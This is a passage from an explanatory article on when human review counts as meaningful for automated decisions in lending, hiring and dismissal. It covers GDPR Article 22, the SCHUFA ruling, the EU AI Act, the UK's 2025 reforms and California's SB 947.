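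European data protection authorities explained what "solely" means in Article 22 in guidelines they adopted in 2018. A person's involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who signs a refusal every minute would probably fail this test. Baum and Laux would still count that officer as in the loop because the process would stop without them, but the legal test also depends on what the officer does.

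Ending someone's benefit has a legal effect. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, and under the guidelines it depends on whether a decision seriously affects a person's circumstances or choices, has a lasting impact, or excludes them from something. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention, so the hypothetical lender's refusals are covered.

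An organisation may still automate such a decision fully in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

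The authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly, so the contract exception doesn't apply if a less intrusive method would work. A lender with enough officers to decide its loans would struggle to rely on it, although the guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software for a first sift. If the lender relies on consent instead, people can't consent freely if refusing means they get no loan. The lender could solve this by letting anyone choose to have an officer decide.

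### When a credit score is the decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency and then make their own decisions. In one case, SCHUFA, a large German agency, argued that it therefore made no decisions itself. The case began after a lender refused someone a loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the data behind the score and asked it to delete an entry the applicant considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

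In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

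A lender can't close that gap by having an officer sign whatever the score suggests. The same reasoning probably applies to a lender's own model, though the Court was not asked about one. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as automated by default if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who often followed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, although officers had the final say. The EDPS offers its recommendation as practical advice, not an interpretation of the law.

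It is hard to tell from agreement alone whether officers are exercising judgement. If they accept 2,985 of the model's 3,000 recommended refusals, they may be signing without reading, or they may have checked carefully and found few mistakes. Planting some wrong refusals among the files would help show which is true. But on a literal reading of the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 might still apply even if officers check carefully, because the Court looked at how strongly the score determines the outcome.

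Employers may face similar questions soon, since European data protection authorities plan a joint enforcement action on recruitment in 2027. Inspectors could ask how often recruiters reverse the software's rejections and what they look at before agreeing with one.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice made the right to contest a decision more useful. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a refused mobile phone contract, it held that people can demand an explanation of how the system used their data. An account of how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but a complicated formula is not. An applicant who earns $42,000 might learn that the lender would have approved the loan if it had recorded an income of $30,000. The applicant would then know that the lender's figure was too low and could send a payslip.

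### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU had not amended Article 22 by early December 2026, but a proposal to do so was under discussion. The European Commission made the proposal in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Article 22 would state when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision.

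AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the present law as a general ban with exceptions and criticizes the Commission for wanting to move away from that. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, makes the same criticism. The three exceptions would remain, so the change of wording may matter less to the lender than the wider contract exception, which would let it automate loan decisions without explaining why its officers couldn't make them.

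National governments have resisted part of this. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), their first compromise text seemed to drop the new structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, rewrites the article but keeps the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Its explanatory text also keeps the Commission's point that an organisation may automate a decision a human could have made. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, lists no further changes to either passage.

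The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has adopted its own position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

### The EU AI Act and control of the system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the system rather than the individual decision. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include those that assess consumers' creditworthiness, screen job applicants or determine who gets public benefits.

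The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Awareness alone may achieve little, because the bias persists even in trained people.

The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. They need authority because an expert who can't change anything offers no protection. In 2020, for example, an algorithm gave about 40% of students in England lower exam grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that the exam regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

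Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It could be enough for a supervisor to watch the lender's system and be able to step in, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that this requirement is disproportionate.

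Other parts of the Act require high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and organisations to monitor them in use. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but they would need Article 22 of the GDPR to seek a new decision, because the Act does not give them a right to one.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 7 May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them, according to Digital Policy Alert. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that national governments gave their final approval on 29 June. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A lender that automates its decisions today therefore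 has to comply with the GDPR but not yet with Article 14.

### The UK's move from permission to appeal

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. They allow most solely automated decisions, even significant ones, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

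A UK lender can therefore let software refuse a loan without asking for consent or proving that automation is necessary. It still needs a general legal basis for using the applicant's data, such as a legitimate business interest.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already set out a test for this in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*. Reviewers must actively check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and should weigh it against all the available data and any other relevant factors. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so the test could change without a new Act.

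If a lender's officers sign off on automated decisions without reviewing them, those decisions count as solely automated in both the UK and the EU. A UK lender may still make them if it provides the safeguards, but an EU lender may do so only if one of the three exceptions applies.

Reviewing only appeals takes much less time than reviewing every application. If 5% of the 3,000 people the lender refuses each month appeal, an officer who spends ten minutes on each case needs 25 hours for the 150 appeals, compared with about 1,670 hours for all 10,000 applications. But if 300 of the refusals are wrong and only one in ten of those people appeals, 270 people are still wrongly refused even if the officer decides every appeal correctly. Robodebt also left errors uncorrected when people didn't appeal.

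People also can't contest an automated decision if they don't know about it. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them and that it is hard to know why an opaque system produced a result. The committee heard about AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It described the existing law as patchy and confused, with no single body coordinating the regulators, and warned that some people harmed by AI would get no redress.

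The committee called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also wanted developers to carry more responsibility, because they can currently pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. If a faulty model leads a lender to refuse an applicant, the applicant's right to appeal against the lender puts little pressure on the company that built the model to fix it.

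### California's rules on dismissal

California's SB 947 became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

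The Act doesn't define "primarily", and it lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for scanning only 60 parcels an hour. A manager opens the scan log, sees 60 parcels an hour and confirms the dismissal. If the worker's scanner was missing every third parcel, both the log and the decision are wrong. To find out, the manager would have to ask the worker or a supervisor, which the Act allows but doesn't require.

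Signing off without opening the log would break the law, because the manager would not have corroborated anything. A quick look at the log might comply, but it would give the worker hardly any more protection.

The employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output. The notice must also name a contact for more information. The worker can request a description of their own data, but the Act provides no right to appeal. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, describes an earlier version that gave workers access to the data itself and covered "deactivation", app-based companies' term for cutting off a worker's account.

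The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Once they show that an employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This provision is useful because a worker can rarely see how a manager reached a decision. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though a court can also order other remedies.

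*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) described the bill as the first of its kind in the United States. The bill doesn't cover hiring.

#### The state's privacy rules

California's privacy regulator has rules on automated decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses that already use such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

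Businesses must tell people about the system in advance, explain its decisions on request and generally let people opt out. A business can automate every initial decision without offering an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision.

These rules would affect few of the hypothetical lender's decisions, because California's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law. SB 947 leaves the rules in force for employers, so a company that automates dismissals may have to follow both the rules and SB 947.

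### Evidence of quality or a human signature

A regulator can easily check whether someone signed a decision, but the signature doesn't show that the decision was right. The law could instead require evidence about the outputs, such as an audited error rate below a fixed limit for every group.

Suppose two lenders each make 10,000 decisions a month. One has officers approve every decision and gets 6% wrong. The other automates everything and can show that its error rate is below 3% in each group. A law that requires a human decision would permit the first lender and forbid the second, even though the second makes at least 300 fewer mistakes a month. This example shows the practical appeal of Huq's right to a better decision, and it fits Green's view that agencies should have to prove that human oversight works before they rely on it.

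Some rules already take the quality of decisions into account. Under California's privacy rules, an employer need not let job applicants opt out of an automated decision system if it uses the system only to assess their ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. By that definition, spending an hour reviewing each file isn't meaningful oversight if it doesn't improve the decisions.

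The reply is that rights belong to individuals, so an applicant whose salary the lender recorded wrongly is entitled to have it corrected, however well the model works for everyone else. A low overall error rate doesn't give that person a loan or an explanation. An individual right also lets applicants act for themselves. If the law only required lenders to send audit results to a regulator, applicants would depend on the regulator having the staff and the will to enforce it.

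This is a strong argument for explanations and appeals, but a weaker one for having a person sign every decision, because a signature gives the applicant no chance to correct the file. The case for having a person decide first is much stronger when a wrong decision does immediate harm, as with detention.

Appeals can also reveal problems with the whole system. Suppose 40 of the lender's 150 appeals in one month succeed, and 30 of those 40 applicants were paid through the same payroll company. The lender would have good reason to suspect an error in the data feed. The GDPR requires organisations to take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate personal data, so an EU lender should also check the files of applicants who were paid through that company but never appealed.
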